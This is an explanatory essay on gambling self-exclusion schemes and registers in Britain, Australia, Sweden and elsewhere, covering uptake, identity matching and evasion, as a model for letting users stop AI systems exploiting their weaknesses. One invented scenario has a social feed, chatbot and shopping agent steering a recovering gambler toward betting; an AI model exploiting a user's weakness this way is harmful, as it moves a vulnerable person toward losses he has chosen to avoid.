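# Gambling self-exclusion schemes and what they teach about letting users bar AI systems from exploiting their weaknesses

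## What self-exclusion is and why it is suggested as a model for AI

Gambling self-exclusion lets people require gambling companies to refuse them service for a set period. Casinos began offering it around 1990, when each request covered a single casino. In several countries, including Britain and Sweden, one request now binds every licensed online gambling company. Self-exclusion relies on customers to identify their own weakness and ask the seller to act on it, whereas most consumer protection starts with a regulator's guess about who needs protecting.

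Social feeds, chatbots and AI agents (AI systems that act over several steps, such as searching, messaging or buying, for a user or a company) deal with people one at a time and can pick up signs of what each person finds hard to resist. This makes self-exclusion an appealing model for AI. If gamblers can bar a casino from serving them, perhaps people with a known addiction could bar these systems from exploiting it. Gambling schemes have run for more than thirty years and researchers have measured them, whereas the AI version is mostly proposed designs and inference.

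### Gambling disorder and the PGSI

Gambling disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis. The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic Criteria for 312.31 Gambling Disorder* require significant distress or impairment and at least four of nine signs within twelve months. The signs are:

- needing to bet growing sums to get the same excitement
- restlessness or irritability when cutting down
- repeated failed attempts to control or stop gambling
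- preoccupation with gambling
- gambling when distressed
- returning another day to win back losses, known as chasing
- lying about the extent of it
- endangering or losing a relationship, job or education
- relying on others for money

The clinician must also rule out a manic episode as the better explanation. The third sign comes close to describing the person self-exclusion is meant for, someone who has tried to stop through willpower alone and failed.

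The World Health Organization's classification of diseases, the ICD-11, also recognises the disorder. *Gambling and gaming disorder*, a guide from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), places it at one end of a continuum, with occasional play at the other. "Hazardous gambling", which raises the risk of harm but doesn't meet the criteria for the disorder, falls between them.

Psychiatrists cannot assess the thousands of people who answer a survey, so many surveys use the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), a questionnaire that researchers developed in Canada in 1999. Ipsos' *Problem Gambling Severity Index* (2023) prints its nine questions in full. The questions cover, for instance, whether the respondent has bet more than they could afford to lose, borrowed money or sold something to gamble, or felt guilty about gambling. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, so the total ranges from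 0 to 27. The bands below, and the share of past-year gamblers in each, come from the 2025 round of the *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, published by Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission.

| PGSI score | Band | Share of people who gambled in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No signs reported | about 77% |
| 1–2 | Low risk | 13.2% |
| 3–7 | Moderate risk | 5.9% |
| 8–27 | Problem gambling | 4.0% |

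Among all adults, including those who don't gamble, 2.4% scored 8 or more, which the Gambling Commission estimates is about 1.3 million people. This survey typically finds higher scores than the older face-to-face ones because people admit to less when an interviewer is asking.

The PGSI cut-off of 8 is a convention, and people with the same score can have quite different problems. Ipsos found that 83% of gamblers who had borrowed or sold something to gamble scored 8 or more, compared with just under a third of those who felt guilty about their gambling. The same analysis suggested that a cut-off of 11 might separate the groups better. The PGSI was also not intended for clinical use.

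People can self-exclude without a clinician's diagnosis or a score on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). In Missouri, applicants declare that they are problem gamblers. Under the British code, customers only have to confirm that they understand the system. In both cases the list records a declared weakness, meaning one that the person has stated. An inferred weakness is one that a system has estimated from behaviour or conversation, whether or not the person has stated it.

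### What the request obliges people to do

Carran (2025), in *Online Self-Exclusion*, describes a binding agreement in which the player promises not to gamble and the operator promises to prevent the player from gambling. The player's promise is a form of precommitment, which means restricting one's own later choices because one expects to choose badly. The operator's promise is a safeguard in case the player tries to gamble anyway. Parke and Rigbye (2014), in *Self-Exclusion as a Gambling Harm Minimisation Measure in Great Britain*, argue that spending limits and timely feedback support a gambler's self-control, while denying access removes the need to rely on it.

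In Britain, gambling operators must enforce self-exclusion as a condition of their licence. The Gambling Commission's code provision *3.5.3*, which covers online and other remote gambling, requires companies to take all reasonable steps to refuse service to a self-excluded person. They must close the person's accounts, return the money in them, and remove access from any self-excluded person they find gambling. Within two days, they must also remove the person's name from their marketing databases or flag it. A company that doesn't comply risks a financial penalty, prosecution or the loss of its licence.

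These duties fall on licensed operators, meaning gambling companies authorised in the country where the customer lives. An unlicensed operator serves customers in a country without that country's licence, so the same company can be licensed for customers in one country and unlicensed for those in another. Most legal systems require a licence wherever a company targets players, but Carran points out that players can still reach sites regulated by another state or by none.

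A register is a central list of self-excluded people that many operators must check. Each operator still has to enforce the exclusions itself, by detecting listed people who try to gamble and stopping them.

A breach is any gambling by a person while excluded, by whatever route. An operator failure occurs when a licensed operator accepts, or markets to, a person it had a duty to exclude. The two often coincide, as when an excluded man opens an account at a licensed betting site and the site takes his money, but either can occur without the other. If he bets with an unlicensed operator, he commits a breach but no licensed operator has failed. If a licensed company emails him a free bet, that is an operator failure even if he deletes the message and so commits no breach.

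Beyond this core, schemes differ in how long exclusion lasts and how it ends. Carran found periods ranging from 24 hours to a lifetime, though some "lifetime" bans end after five, seven or twelve years. Some schemes let people revoke the request early, while others keep it in force until the person takes an active step to end it. Schemes also differ in who is held responsible for a breach. Under the British code, the company risks a penalty. In Missouri, applicants accept that staying out is their own responsibility, and the state can charge them with trespassing if they are found inside a casino. Anyone adapting the model for another industry has to choose among these rules.

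### From one building to a whole country

Self-exclusion lets gamblers ask a casino to ban them, whereas casinos bar people for their own reasons, such as cheating, unruly behaviour or links to organised crime. Nowatzki and Williams (2002), in *Casino Self-Exclusion Programmes*, date the first formal programme to 1989 in Manitoba, where it coincided with the opening of Canada's first permanent, year-round casino. The Dutch operator Holland Casino followed in 1990 and a tribal casino in Connecticut in 1994. In the typical programme, an applicant filled in a form, was photographed and received a number to call for counselling. The casino took the applicant's name off its mailing list, and its security staff watched for them. Gamblers who did not trust themselves to stay away now had someone else to stop them, but the ban did not keep them out of other casinos nearby.

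Missouri dealt with that gap early, more or less by accident. The blog post *Missouri's Introduction of Self-Exclusion* (2011), drawing on an essay by someone who helped to create the scheme, traces it to a 1995 news story about the state's list of involuntarily barred people. A man who could not control his gambling learned of the list and asked whether the state could ban him too. According to the Missouri Gaming Commission, he wanted to be banned from all of the state's casino boats as part of his recovery. In 1996 the commission created a statewide list that banned people for life, with no procedure for removal. People can now apply to leave after five years. The commission describes the programme as the first of its kind in the United States, which is right for state-run lists, though the Connecticut casino had acted two years earlier. The list does not cover casinos outside Missouri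 because, according to the commission's *Problem Gambling List Frequently Asked Questions*, it has no power over them.

A company-wide ban closes a different gap. A casino group may market properties in many places to the same customers, so a person barred from one could still be invited to another. Caesars, the American casino group, says that in 1999 it became the first gaming company to let guests give up their playing privileges at every property it owned, managed or operated. That date is uncertain, because *21 and over*, a later report in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, describes the company as still preparing to extend self-exclusion across its entire gaming portfolio. Ontario made a similar change under public ownership. Three commercial casinos opened there between 1994 and 1996, each with its own programme. The province eventually combined these programmes, and in December 1999 a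 new one covered all its lottery corporation's sites, including slot machines at 15 racetracks.

Bans that cover only one company seem weak online, where a customer can easily switch to a rival's site. The Gambling Commission's *3.5.4*, a code of good practice, advises operators to encourage self-excluding customers to consider extending the exclusion to the other companies they use, but the customers have to arrange this themselves. The burden was heavier in betting shops. A treatment worker whom Parke and Rigbye surveyed described clients who had to enter each shop they were trying to avoid, fill in a form and supply photographs. Parke and Rigbye add that patchy exclusion penalises the more responsible operators, since the customers they turn away can spend the money elsewhere. Only one of the 26 operators in their small, self-selected survey thought each company should go on managing its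 own exclusions. Most favoured a shared scheme but doubted that it was feasible yet.

National registers spare people from having to make a separate request to each gambling operator. Sweden's began on 1 January 2019, according to the Swedish Gambling Authority. Britain's online register, GAMSTOP, launched in 2018, according to *Rethinking self-exclusion and its role in gambling harm reduction*, published by IAGR, an international association of gambling regulators. The Gambling Commission then required online operators to join from March 2020 (*Online operators required to participate in GAMSTOP from March*, 2020), so one request replaced more than 200.

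These schemes did not develop in a neat order, since Missouri's statewide list is older than the Caesars programme. *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System*, a Swiss survey study, notes that many jurisdictions still handle exclusion venue by venue. Even where one request covers many venues, it usually applies to only one category of gambling. IAGR's *Voluntary self-exclusion approaches* describes a British system with separate schemes for online gambling, casinos and betting shops, and an Australian national register that covers only online and telephone betting. Each expansion of self-exclusion covered more of the gambling industry, but nothing outside it.

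### Refusing a customer and serving one without exploitation

Suppose a man in Britain is recovering from a betting addiction and has joined the national self-exclusion register, so every licensed betting site must turn him away. One evening he uses three services that aren't gambling sites. His social feed moves from football clips to a tipster's videos. He tells a chatbot that he is £300 short on his rent and asks how to raise it by Friday, and its suggestions include a bookmaker's introductory offer. He asks a shopping agent to find a cheap football shirt, and the best price comes bundled with casino credit. In this invented but plausible case, any of the three services could steer him to a casino, including an unlicensed one that never checks the register.

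The register does not cover these services because it works through gambling licences, which they do not hold. The British marketing rule comes closest, as it requires gambling companies to remove listed people in their databases from the audience of an advertisement or message, which is called suppression. The rule exempts blanket marketing to a geographical area. It does not address a feed that chooses posts for each viewer, which is neither a gambling company's database nor blanket marketing.

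Giving the chatbot's developer a copy of the self-exclusion list would not solve the problem, because the casino's remedy, refusing to serve the man, would not work for a chatbot. A casino can fulfil its whole duty by refusing him because it sells the one thing he wants to avoid. If the chatbot refused him, he would lose its help with the rent, job applications and perhaps the addiction, so he would have good reason to hide his gambling. He is asking the chatbot to keep helping him without exploiting his weakness. Exploitation here means using a person's weakness to move them towards something they have said, or would say on reflection, they do not want.

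A ban on exploiting a weakness is harder to specify and to check than a bar on entry. An inspector can establish whether a betting account is closed, but cannot tell from the chatbot's answer about the rent whether the system was exploiting the man's addiction or would have made the same suggestion to anyone. The inspector would have to compare the answer he got with the answers other people get. Even a perfect match would not show that he was safe, since a suggestion most people would ignore may be the one he most needed not to see. "Leave the weakness alone" therefore covers two demands. The system must never use the weakness, and it must avoid suggestions that the weakness makes harmful. It can meet the first by knowing nothing about the weakness, but it has to know about it to meet the second.

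The man may also want help with gambling-related tasks for good reasons, such as adding up his losses from a bank statement, writing to a creditor, installing blocking software or finding a counsellor. A filter that removed every mention of betting would block this help too. Missouri's scheme deals with a small version of this problem. The Missouri Gaming Commission lets casino employees who are on the list enter a casino to do their jobs, provided that they do not gamble there. The rule is workable because placing a bet is a visible act, separate from dealing cards or mopping a floor. Permitted help and forbidden nudges are harder to separate in a conversation with an assistant, because both can appear in the same paragraph.

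The gambling model is clear if the man asks the assistant outright for a site that will take his bets. Under the logic of precommitment, his earlier request outranks the present one until the exclusion period ends. The model is much less helpful if he asks for tonight's odds on a match he was going to watch anyway.

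## Who signs up, and why many who need it do not

People who self-exclude ask a company to refuse them something they expect to want later. Economists have a theory that addresses why the earlier wish should win and why anyone would sign up for a ban instead of simply staying away. It also predicts that many people who would benefit from a ban will never ask for one.

### Why someone would pay to be turned away

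Some smokers carry no cigarettes so that they have to beg for each one. Schelling argued in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (1978) that such people behave as if two people were competing for control, one who wants healthy lungs and one who loves tobacco. The one who loves tobacco needs to take control only occasionally to ruin the other's plan. Schelling's later essay *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980) opens with the passage of the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses learns that he must have his crew tie him up before he hears the Sirens.

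The economist David Laibson credits Robert Strotz with the first formal economic theory of commitment, published in 1956. Laibson's work in the 1990s popularized the subject with a simple model of present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now.

Standard economic models assume that people discount the future at a steady rate, so their preference between two future dates stays the same as the dates approach. Present bias can make that preference change. *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) gives an effect felt now a weight of 1 and an effect x periods away a weight of β × δˣ. Delta (δ) is the ordinary steady discount, and beta (β), which is below 1 for a present-biased person, further reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) gives an example. In February, almost anyone would choose seven hours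 of unpleasant work on 1 April over eight hours on 15 April, but when 1 April arrives, most people are inclined to put the work off and do the eight hours.

Gambling has the same structure, with the pleasure first and the harm afterwards. Suppose a Saturday night session gives a man 10 units of pleasure and later causes him 15 units of harm through debt, lost sleep and arguments. Let β be 0.6 and, for simplicity, let δ be 1.

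| When he judges the session | Pleasure | Later cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, the day before | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 15 = 9 | −3 |
| Saturday night | 10 | 0.6 × 15 = 9 | +1 |

He gambles on Saturday night, but on Friday, when the pleasure and the cost both still lie ahead, he would rather the casino turned him away. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour judging the choice by the long view, with β set to 1, though they acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a standard. In this example, the long view makes the session a loss of 5, which agrees with his preference on Friday.

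Whether the gambler signs up depends on what he expects of himself. If he foresees on Friday that he will give in on Saturday, a ban is worth 3 units to him, and he will put up with any bother smaller than that to get one. If he expects to be as level-headed on Saturday as he is on Friday, he predicts that he will stay away without help, so even a short form seems a waste of time. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people sophisticated if they foresee their own weakness and naive if they don't, and point out that only sophisticated people would want to restrict their own choices.

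A small misjudgment is enough to remove the man's demand for the register. If he thinks his β will be 0.7 on Saturday when it will really be 0.6, he expects the sum to be 10 − 10.5 = −0.5, and so expects to resist narrowly. He therefore sees no use for the register, even though he knows he has a weakness.

The same bias can delay the sign-up itself. Suppose that registering takes 4 units of effort and embarrassment. On Thursday he plans to register on Friday, because the effort counts as only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and the saving is 3. On Friday the effort counts as the full 4, which is more than the saving, so he puts it off. A person can keep doing this for a long time while sincerely intending to register.

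Without a ban, foreseeing one's own weakness may even make things worse. O'Donoghue and Rabin modelled a pleasure that a person can take only once. In their model, people who expected to give in later saw less point in holding out, so they took it sooner than people who expected to resist.

Outside economists' experiments, people rarely buy commitments of this kind. To explain why, Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, modeled someone who keeps postponing a chore and can set a binding deadline in advance. He assumed a present-bias parameter (β) of 0.7 and a chore that takes about $20 worth of time. When setting the deadline cost $5, most of the demand for it disappeared, and people who partly underestimated their own bias wanted it even less. He adds that free or nearly free commitments may attract people. His dollar figures don't carry over to gambling,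 where people may be addicted and someone losing their rent money has far more at stake than his procrastinator, but small amounts of hassle probably deter gamblers too.

### How many people with a gambling problem have signed up

The broadest evidence comes from *International Prevalence of Self-exclusion From Gambling* (Bijker, Booth and colleagues, 2023), which pooled 15 population surveys, 12 from Australia and three from North America. Eleven surveys measured use of self-exclusion and five measured awareness of it. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

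| Group | Had self-excluded | Knew about self-exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 0.26% (0.16–0.43) | 11.1% (6.7–17.9) |
| PGSI 1–2, low risk | 0.53% (0.05–5.48) | 57.8% (42.9–71.4) |
| PGSI 3–7, moderate risk | 2.5% (1.3–4.7) | 67.3% (58.6–74.9) |
| PGSI 8–27, problem gambling | 15.2% (11.0–19.4) | 81.4% (58.4–93.2) |

About one in seven people with problem gambling had self-excluded, compared with one in 40 of those at moderate risk. The one-in-seven figure is based on only 354 people. The awareness figures by PGSI band come from two Queensland surveys with even fewer problem gamblers, 149 in total.

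The pooled estimate that 11% of all adults know about self-exclusion is almost certainly too low. Four of the five surveys asked only some of their respondents about it, but the estimate counts everyone who wasn't asked as unaware. Across the five surveys, between 24% and 57% of those asked knew about self-exclusion. The Iowa survey, the only one that asked everyone, found 24%.

The figure for how many people use self-exclusion has a similar flaw, which Bijker and colleagues acknowledge. Many surveys asked about self-exclusion only if respondents had gambled in the past year or scored above some PGSI threshold, so they missed the people the scheme helped most, those who signed up, stopped gambling and recovered.

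Surveys of web panels, whose members have agreed to take surveys, give higher figures. *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020) found that 7% of past-year online gamblers in Sweden had self-excluded at some time. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023), a later survey of all past-year gamblers there, found 9%. Bijker and colleagues left panel surveys out because, in Britain, panels had produced estimates of gambling two to almost four times as high as other surveys did. Sweden's single national register may also attract more people, and these surveys can't separate that effect from overestimation by panels.

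Company records avoid the survey problem. *Self-exclusion from gambling* (Kraus, Loy and colleagues, 2022) compared seven countries and states and found that only Norway could give the exact share of its gamblers who self-excluded. That share was about 1.75% in 2019, including people who took only a week off. For Germany, the paper cites an estimate that the register held about 5% of people with a current gambling disorder and 15% of those who had ever had one.

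In the pooled surveys, roughly one in five problem gamblers had not heard of self-exclusion, but six in seven had not used it. The two figures come from different surveys, so the gap between them is approximate, but it is too large for lack of awareness to be the only reason. Some people who know about the ban may expect to manage without it, and others may find signing up too awkward or shameful.

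Kraus and colleagues conclude that self-exclusion can help individuals but has little effect on gambling harm across a population as long as so few problem gamblers use it. If people responded to an AI register of declared weaknesses as they have to gambling schemes, which is a guess, most people with those weaknesses would not sign up, and the register would have the same limitation.

### What the British and Australian totals mean

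In July 2026, Gamstop (2026) counted 614,738 people on its online register. According to the Gambling Commission's survey, 1.3 million adults (2.4%) score 8 or more on the PGSI. The number on the register equals 47% of that group, but this is not the share of problem gamblers who have registered.

The register holds no PGSI scores, so nobody can tell from these totals how many of the 614,738 are among the 1.3 million. Some people sign up with low scores. Others had high scores and then stopped gambling, so the survey no longer counts them, though they stay on the register for up to five years. The survey also counts people whose problem is with betting shops or slot machines, which Gamstop doesn't cover. It is limited to England, Scotland and Wales, while the register also includes Northern Ireland.

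The 47% is better read as a rough ceiling, which Britain would reach only if everyone on the register scored 8 or more. To measure coverage properly, researchers have to ask people with high scores whether they have signed up, as the surveys in the meta-analysis did. The register's total still shows that self-exclusion is no longer rare. Gamstop says 2.8% of Hull's residents are on it.

BetStop, Australia's self-exclusion register for online and telephone betting, opened in August 2023. By 30 June 2026, 65,430 people had signed up, according to *BetStop* statistics from the Australian Communications and Media Authority, which oversees the register. Of these, 40,160 still had an active exclusion, and the other 25,270 had completed their term or cancelled early.

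Lack of awareness is a bigger factor in Australia. The government-commissioned *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* (Eccles, 2025) cites a survey in which only 33.5% of people who had bet in the past year, and 26.5% of all adults, knew of the register. About two-thirds of recent bettors therefore could not have chosen to sign up, however well they understood their own weakness. Eccles also found that many general practitioners and frontline support services had never heard of BetStop.

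### Age, length of exclusion and the football calendar

The people who sign up are mostly men and increasingly young. More than seven in ten new Gamstop registrants are men, and the proportion is similar in Sweden. In the first half of 2026, Gamstop's registrations rose by 16% from a year earlier, with a monthly record of 12,236 in May. Registrations among under-25s rose by 26%, and that group now makes up nearly a third of all self-exclusions. In Australia, 46% of the people who have joined BetStop were 30 or younger.

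These totals can't show whether more young people are getting into trouble or the same number are asking for help sooner. Gamstop leans towards the second explanation because 38% of its younger users choose the minimum term of six months, which it takes to mean that they use the register as a preventive tool. That may be right, but people might also choose a short ban because they underestimate their weakness or want a break before going back to gambling.

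Some people may sign up for reasons that have little to do with self-control. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn researchers against treating every commitment as proof that someone foresaw a lapse. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (2024), a review of 55 studies, describes one platform where a fifth of self-excluders had gambled online for less than 24 hours, and half had held their account for less than a week. Bijker and colleagues report that money trouble is the main reason people give for self-excluding. Others want to regain control or reduce conflict with people close to them.

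More than half of the people now on Gamstop chose five years, the longest term, and about a quarter chose six months. Counting only current registrants overstates the popularity of long bans, because people who choose shorter terms leave the list sooner. The distortion can be large. Of everyone who has ever registered with BetStop, 38% chose a lifetime ban and 18% chose the three-month minimum. Among people with an active exclusion there, Eccles reports lifetime shares of 56% for those who have not named a support person and 70% for those who have.

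Gamstop found that sign-ups during the 2026 World Cup typically fell while England were playing and rose afterwards, with the clearest spikes on the next working day. It has seen the same pattern around earlier tournaments. The worked example predicts something similar, because a ban has least appeal when the bet is worth +1. The pattern may also have simpler causes. People are busy watching during the match, and by the next working day those who bet on it know what they have lost. People seem readiest to sign up in the days after a big match, so a scheme that made them wait for an appointment would miss some of them.

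### Shame and the support person

Bijker and colleagues note that, in reviews of the research, the main barriers to signing up include laborious registration, shame and embarrassment. These barriers used to go together because many people had to sign up face to face. Online registers let people sign up without that conversation, but the reluctance to tell anyone remains. BetStop provides an unusually direct measure of it.

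People who join BetStop can name up to five support persons, such as a partner or a friend. The register alerts these supporters if the user tries to cancel early, extends the ban, nears the end of it or removes them from the role. Naming someone therefore makes it harder to back out unnoticed. Only about one in ten active users has named anyone.

In research for ACMA that Eccles reports, 62% of registrants knew they could name someone. Of those who knew and chose not to, 45% considered their gambling a private matter to deal with themselves, 34% simply didn't want to, and 30% felt too embarrassed to ask. Some didn't want to worry the person they would have asked.

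Seventy per cent of those who named a support person said it helped them manage their gambling, and in ACMA's data, people who cancelled early were less likely to have named one. Eccles takes this as a reason to encourage more people to name someone. But the figures can't show that the support person is the cause, since someone willing to tell their partner about the problem may already be more determined to stop. People who name someone under pressure from a sign-up screen may benefit less.

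Many gamblers are also reluctant to seek other kinds of help. In the British survey, 3.4% of past-year gamblers had sought any kind of support for their own gambling. An earlier review by Bijker's team found that about one in five people with problem gambling had ever sought help, not far above the one in seven who had self-excluded. Self-exclusion may appeal to people who avoid treatment. When one study offered self-excluders a session with a counsellor at the start and end of their ban, only 15% went on to professional treatment. Requiring counselling before sign-up could therefore deter many of the people who now join a scheme.

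### What gets more people to sign up

Making registration quick is the best-supported idea in theory, and users agree with it. BetStop users told Eccles that they valued the speed of signing up. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* summarises an Australian study in which people in a multi-venue scheme said that its most helpful feature was being able to exclude themselves from several venues at once, and that paperless enrolment made joining easier. But these views come only from people who did sign up. Neither the review nor the meta-analysis describes a proper test, which would compare enrolment under easy and difficult procedures.

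Quick registration also makes it harder to match a person to a betting account, because the register collects fewer details. Eccles warns against solving that problem by making registration slower. He also rejected a suggestion, mainly from betting companies, that BetStop should offer only lifetime bans, because short terms are popular and removing them might put people off. That is a reasonable inference from the choices people make now, though no one has tried lifetime-only bans there.

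Publicity matters because people can't use a register they haven't heard of. Eccles recommends a continuing national campaign paid for by the betting industry, a direct link to BetStop in gambling advertisements, and separate efforts to inform doctors and financial counsellors. Friends and relatives also need to know about the register, since they often suggest getting help. Registrants most commonly learn of BetStop from betting sites and apps (17%), followed by news stories and word of mouth (16% each). Much of the promotion therefore depends on companies that lose customers when people register. A check during the review found several sites without the required link.

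The available figures do not isolate the effect of past advertising on registrations. ACMA spent A$452,500 on promotion between August 2023 and June 2025, and Eccles judged its first campaign effective but limited in scope and duration. New registrations fell from 25,973 in the register's first ten months to 18,869 in the following year, then rose to 20,588 in the year after the campaign ended. An initial rush of people who had been waiting for a register would explain the fall.

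The evidence for direct messages is stronger, but it concerns deposit limits, a milder tool that caps how much a customer can pay in. In a trial described in the 2024 review, Heirene and Gainsbury messaged customers of Australian betting sites and compared them with a control group, about 25,000 people in all. Only 0.71% of those who got a message set a limit, though that was about nine times the 0.08% in the control group. In another trial, by Ivanova and colleagues, prompts also led more people to set limits, but recipients did not gamble any less.

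The review suggests that such prompts achieve so little partly because many gamblers think protective tools are for people who already have a problem, and don't see themselves that way. This is a bigger obstacle to self-exclusion than to deposit limits, because a cautious customer can set a limit without admitting to a problem, while joining the exclusion list in a place like Missouri means declaring oneself a problem gambler.

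## How a national register recognises and blocks a person

Security staff enforced the first casino bans using photographs. Online betting companies never see their customers, so a national register has to recognise people by comparing the details they gave when opening a betting account with those they gave when asking for the ban. Australia's BetStop is the clearest example because Eccles examined how it matches these details in the statutory review that the government released in February 2026.

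### Joining and proving identity

To join BetStop, a person gives their name, date of birth, home address, email address and phone number. The register sends an email and a one-time passcode to confirm that the person controls the inbox and the phone. It then checks the name, birth date and address against a document such as a driving licence or passport. According to BetStop's *Identity Verification Data Collection Notice*, this step uses the government's Document Verification Service and needs the person's express consent. More than half of registrants finish within five minutes, and about 95% register online without help.

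The document check ties the entry to an official identity and makes it harder, though not impossible, to sign up somebody else. Dataworks Group, which runs BetStop under contract, has found people registering others without their consent, and such cases can take a long time to sort out.

Other countries check identity differently. Britain's register, GAMSTOP, uses two private firms, the credit reference agency TransUnion and the identity-checking company Onfido, according to its *Online Privacy Policy*. Applicants in France used to fill in paper forms and attend an interview at a police station. In 2025 France replaced this with an online check using a document and a live selfie, according to SBC News' *ANJ deploys sophisticated self-exclusion for all French gamblers*. The French regulator, ANJ, aims to activate each ban within a day.

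### How a betting company checks the list

Each betting company sends its customers' details to the BetStop register, which returns whether each customer is on it. The companies never receive a copy of the list. Several would prefer the register to notify all of them whenever someone joins, which would spare them the constant checking. Eccles rejected the idea on privacy grounds. Close to 200 licensed online betting companies in Australia, some of them very small, would all hold the names of people who have asked for protection from gambling. A leaked copy would be valuable to the sort of marketer those people are trying to avoid.

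Ireland's planned register will be more open. Under the Irish Statute Book's *Gambling Regulation Act 2024* (2024), licensed online companies will be able to view entries in real time. Each entry will also list the gambling accounts the person already holds, and the regulator will write to the companies concerned, which must refund any balance within seven days. Listing the accounts removes much of the guesswork about existing ones, provided people remember them all, but it can't help with accounts opened later.

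BetStop answers a query about one customer in 2.5 milliseconds on average. By the end of 2024, companies had made more than 21.9 billion checks, or roughly 44 million a day since the launch. Ten companies made about 95% of these checks, so the larger companies must be checking the same customers repeatedly.

Australian law forbids companies to open an account for a registered person, take a bet from them or send them marketing, but it leaves each company to decide how to comply, including how often to check the register. A company that ran its checks overnight could take bets all afternoon from someone who had registered at noon. Companies share the register's costs according to how many checks they make, so checking more often costs them more. Some asked to pay by market share instead, arguing that the fee discourages frequent checking. Eccles kept the fee, partly because nobody has good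 enough figures on market share, and noted that companies that check less run a higher risk of breaking the law.

Sweden's register, Spelpaus, checks every attempt to log in to a licensed site, as Håkansson and Komzia describe. An exclusion can take effect at the next login even if the company hasn't yet closed the account. Sweden also gives residents a personal identity number, which makes it possible to look up one exact number in a register instead of working out whether two slightly different names and addresses belong to the same person.

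### Why matches fail

BetStop and the betting companies verify different details. The companies identify customers under anti-money-laundering law, which requires only a full name and either an address or a date of birth. Many use a version of the check that also accepts a preferred name.

A woman might join BetStop as Katherine, using the address on her driving licence, but bet as Kate through an account that still lists her old flat and a phone number she gave up two years ago. She gave correct details both times, but the two records may now share only a surname and a birth date. If the register needs more than that for a match, the company's check will show Kate as not listed.

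Keeping old details helps a register recognise people whose betting accounts are out of date. According to GAMSTOP's *Can I delete information from my self exclusion*, British users can add a new address, email or phone number at any time but cannot delete an old one, and a new name requires proof such as a marriage certificate. A forgotten betting account may still carry an old address, so deleting that address from the register could remove the only detail linking the account to the person. In Australia, some of the people Eccles consulted wanted registrants to confirm their details from time to time.

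Companies also cause failures. In March 2024, ACMA's *Compliance updates* warned them about sending customer data in the wrong form, mishandling the register's error messages and relying on outdated checks of whether a customer was listed. A company that takes an error message to mean "not listed" lets excluded customers bet. Evans (2026), in *BetStop failures put Palmerbet's self exclusion controls under scrutiny*, describes a failure involving a customer of the bookmaker Palmerbet who joined BetStop in September 2023. Palmerbet gave inaccurate personal information for the customer, took bets from them on 18 occasions between December 2024 and February 2025, and did not close the account until almost 18 months after the customer registered.

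Some people get round the ban by altering their details or by betting through a friend or relative. Australia's ABC reported in 2024 that one excluded person had lost more than A$70,000 after opening an account with details that differed from the register's. Better matching could catch some people who alter their details, but not those who use someone else's account, because the details on it are that other person's real ones.

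Nobody knows how common any of this is. ACMA, the regulator, was receiving about 20 to 30 complaints a month about deliberate evasion and said the number was falling. Of the 669 complaints it had received about BetStop by the end of August 2025, 53% were about excluded people who were able to bet and 17.6% were about excluded people who could open accounts. ACMA, Dataworks and the industry all think evasion is rare, but complaints are a poor guide to it because a person who has found a way to keep gambling has little reason to report it, at least until they run out of money.

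BetStop has trouble matching names even though the law requires betting companies to verify every customer's identity. A social media or chatbot service may have only a user's email address, so a register for AI systems would have less to compare unless those services collected more identity data.

### Strict and loose matching

Fuzzy matching links records that are similar but not identical. Software scores how alike two records are and treats them as belonging to the same person if the score passes a threshold. "John Smith" and "Jon Smith" with the same birth date would score highly, whereas an exact comparison would treat them as different people.

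Dataworks and the betting companies have both adopted the technique. The register can use it to catch spelling variations, and companies can use it to find duplicate accounts in their own records. Eccles advises companies not to use it when they verify a new customer. If a company accepts "Jon" as close enough to the "John" on a licence and then sends "Jon" to the register, the match may fail.

A lower threshold stops more excluded people but also blocks more customers who never asked for a ban. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 accounts, 10,000 of them held by people on the register. The error rates here are illustrative because BetStop has published none.

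| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Registered people missed | 2% | 1% |
| Other customers wrongly matched | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Registered people who slip through | 200 | 100 |
| Other customers blocked | 990 | 1,980 |
| Share of all blocks that are mistakes | 9.2% | 16.7% |

The looser rule stops another 100 registered people and blocks another 990 customers by mistake, about ten for every extra person it catches. It may still be the better rule, because a customer blocked by mistake can usually prove the error with a document, while a registered person who gets through can lose their savings in a weekend. The case for it would be weaker if a mistaken match permanently closed an account before its owner could object.

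There are so many mistaken blocks because most customers aren't on the register, and even a tiny error rate adds up across 990,000 people. If only 1,000 of the million were registered, the strict rule would block 980 of them and 999 other people, so just over half of the blocks would be wrong. Matching has to be much more accurate for a small register than for a large one to keep the same proportion of blocks correct.

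More accurate data can reduce both kinds of error at once. With a verified phone number, the register can tell two John Smiths apart and still recognise one of them after he moves house. Eccles therefore recommended that the regulator, Dataworks and industry specialists form a working group. Its long-term aim would be for the register and the betting companies to collect the same details without slowing registration.

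The Australian Government's *Interactive Gambling Amendment (Gambling Reform) Bill 2026 Bill overview* (2026) explains that a company could leave out a phone number or send the wrong birth date and still comply with the Interactive Gambling Act, because the rules on what data to send were unenforceable. The May 2026 draft proposed making those rules enforceable. Parliament passed the reform package in August, and most of it starts on 1 January 2027, according to the Australian Government's *Gambling reforms 2026* (2026).

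### The "free shot"

Betting companies told Eccles that some people exploit failed matches for profit. They register with incorrect details so that the match will fail, then bet and keep any winnings. If they lose, they reveal that they are on the register and demand their money back. This gives them a "free shot", a bet on which they can't lose money.

An ordinary customer who makes a $100 even-money bet with a 48% chance of winning loses $4 on average (0.48 × $100 − 0.52 × $100 = −$4). If the company refunds every losing stake, the bettor gains $48 on average. If it refunds half of them, the average gain is $22. Betting and then claiming back the losses would remain profitable on average until the company refused about 92% of the claims.

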